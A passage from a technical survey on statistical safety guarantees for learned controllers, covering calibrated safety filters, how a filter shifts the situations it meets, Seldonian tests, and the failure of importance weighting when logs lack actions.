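- **Safety latent:** the world model stays unchanged, and a separate encoder learns from the labels alone.

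The same small classifier was trained on each latent and calibrated to a 2% miss rate, using one failure from each of 598 held-out runs.

| | Planner latent | Joint latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block collisions accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
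| Goals reached with the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the permitted miss rate, but the two with high overlap refused about twice as many safe actions as the third. In the planner test, those two stopped the ball short of the goal in most runs. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of its runs ended in a collision, compared with 7% when it used the safety latent.

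The filter on the planner latent also had a serious weakness that didn't show in its average miss rate. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter gave both scenes the same verdict in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The images showed the block, but the encoder had discarded it. The filter still met its overall target because most of the dangerous actions in the log were dangerous for other reasons. Engineers could calibrate separately for each known kind of failure, but for a 2% target miss rate they would need at least 49 recorded failures of each kind.

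The overlap does not fully determine how many safe actions a trained filter refuses. When the same classifier received the exact positions of the ball and the block, it refused 25.9% of safe actions. That is more than it refused with the safety latent, even though the exact positions contain everything relevant. At a permitted miss rate of 20%, all three designs refused only about 4% of safe actions. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. For the safety latent, it was 52–54% with 50 clusters and 37% with 200, so comparisons are meaningful only at the same resolution. The planner test is less controlled than the others because the safety latent's filter used a different classifier, which Mootz and colleagues had trained together with the latent's encoder.

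Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, found a similar pattern on a real robot arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle, either filled with rice or empty. No encoder could tell which from the camera images, but a touch sensor in the gripper helps. Before calibration, the camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues then calibrated a filter with the touch sensor and one without it on 50 recorded spills, with a permitted miss rate of 12%. Both let through 14% of pours from the filled bottle. With the empty bottle, the camera-only filter allowed 18% of the harmless pours, while the filter with touch allowed 60%.

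### A filter changes the situations it meets

The recorded failures happened when no filter was in use. Once a filter intervenes, it prevents many failures like these, so those that still happen tend to be ones it misses. A planner can make this worse by searching for actions that the filter will accept. In the maze experiment, the guarantee covers the random actions in the log. Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the guarantee to actions that a planner proposes.

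Feldman and colleagues observed this effect with the quadcopter. When they made its controller treat the flagged region as an obstacle, crashes fell only from 52% to 32%, and the remaining ones clustered at the corners of the pillars, outside the flagged region. Crashes fell to 14% when they instead left the controller unchanged until its plan entered the flagged region, then steered towards a recorded safe path. With this method, the quadcopter flies as it did in the calibration runs until the warning, so the guarantee on warnings still applies, though it does not cover the steering that follows.

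Other road users can also react when a vehicle changes its behaviour. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) simulated vehicles that predict each other's movements and keep a distance based on past prediction errors. They calibrated this distance on runs in which no vehicle kept it. When three vehicles then used it, 40.4% of actual positions fell outside the predicted range, against a target of 10%. When only one of two vehicles used it, 0.3% fell outside, against a target of 15%, and that vehicle made long detours or got stuck. Both tests broke the assumption that vehicles would behave as they had in the calibration runs, which led to too little caution in the first test and too much in the second. Binny and Dixit met both targets by collecting new runs after each change, then retraining and recalibrating, which a fixed log does not allow.

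Other remedies also need knowledge from outside the log. A threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy, as *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains. That paper and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) both widen the margin by the most that a change of policy could add to the error, which requires knowing how strongly the errors can respond to such a change. The calibration data can instead be reweighted to match the new policy, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the weights are hard to compute in high-dimensional problems. ACoFi, the filter from the previous section, adjusts its threshold during use. The paper that presents it, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), describes the result as a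 soft guarantee.

The most direct check is to run the finished system, including its filter, from new starting states and count the failures, as *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) proposes. As with the clean records in the first section, 299 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Outside a simulator, though, any of those runs could end in a real crash.

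### Tests that can return "no solution found"

A different kind of test uses held-out records to judge a whole policy before anyone deploys it, and rejects the policy if the evidence is too weak. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, set out a general framework for such algorithms. They called them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A typical one has four steps:

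1. The user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a permitted error probability δ.
2. The algorithm splits the data in two and uses one part to choose a candidate policy.
3. It uses the other part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's measure that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is zero or below, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

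The split guards against the optimizer's curse, but the problem returns if the user keeps testing new candidates on the same held-out data. If 20 unacceptable candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, with the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more common than under the existing treatment. An ordinary algorithm often proposed treatments that violated this constraint, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. But the constraint limits only an average, relative to current practice, so it is much weaker than a hard constraint. Thomas and colleagues also say their framework does not address undesirable behaviour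 that the user never considered.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) extends this approach to training models on human feedback. It uses a Seldonian test and can also return "no solution found" if there is too little data. *SNPL* (2025) extends the approach too, but returns the baseline policy when no candidate passes. This counts as safe because *SNPL* measures safety relative to the baseline, but the baseline may itself be dangerous.

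*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) applied such a test to training data for 15 DSRL tasks. The method selects the runs that look safest and uses 200 randomly drawn, labelled runs to check that at most 25% of the selection exceeds the cost limit. With a permitted error probability of 10%, it certified the data for four tasks and did not certify the other 11. When only 5% of the selected runs were allowed to exceed the limit, it certified nothing. Haroon and Fleming also prove that more labels would not help if every possible selection contains too many runs over the limit.

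Such a certificate is easy to misread, because the guarantee limits the probability that the test issues a certificate and is wrong, not the probability that a certificate is wrong once issued. In Haroon and Fleming's experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, the test issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, well within the permitted 10%, but every one of those certificates was wrong. They therefore recommend reporting, alongside the certificate, how often the test would issue one.

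Certifying that the training data is safe does not guarantee that a policy trained on it will be safe. Haroon and Fleming trained policies to imitate only runs within the cost limit, but the policies still exceeded it in three of 20 tasks.

### Importance weighting and missing actions

A test that uses old records to evaluate a new policy has to correct for the difference between that policy and the behaviour policy, which produced the records. Importance weighting does this by multiplying each record's contribution by the probability that the new policy would take the logged action, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy took it. If operators braked hard 10% of the time in some situation and the new policy would do so 50% of the time, each record of hard braking in that situation counts five times.

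This fails when the log lacks an action that the new policy takes. Suppose the new policy takes a familiar action 60% of the time and an untried one 40% of the time. The familiar action fails in 1% of cases and the untried one in 50%, so the policy's true failure rate is 20.6%. The log contains only the familiar action, so the weighted estimate is 0.6 × 1% = 0.6%. A longer log makes this estimate more precise without correcting it, so a safety test based on it could pass the policy with high confidence. *DOLCE* (2025) explains that the size of the error depends on how often the new policy takes actions missing from the log. According to *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026), what those actions contribute cannot be identified from the logs without added assumptions.

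Estimating the success rate instead errs on the side of caution. The familiar action contributes 0.6 × 99% = 59.4%, and the untried one again contributes nothing, so the failure rate could be as high as 40.6%. Manski's bounds would give the same range, 0.6% to 40.6%, which contains the true rate. If the behaviour policy's probabilities are known, the average weight can also be used to detect the missing data. It should be about 1, but here it is 0.6 because 40% of what the new policy does is missing from the log.

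Rare actions cause a different problem because their weights become very large, as *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) points out. If operators had taken the untried action in 0.1% of cases, each record of it would count 400 times. The estimated failure rate would be correct on average over many logs, but not in any single log of 1,000 records. In 61% of such logs, the action never fails, so the estimate is again about 0.6%. In the others, each recorded failure of the action adds 40 percentage points to the estimate.
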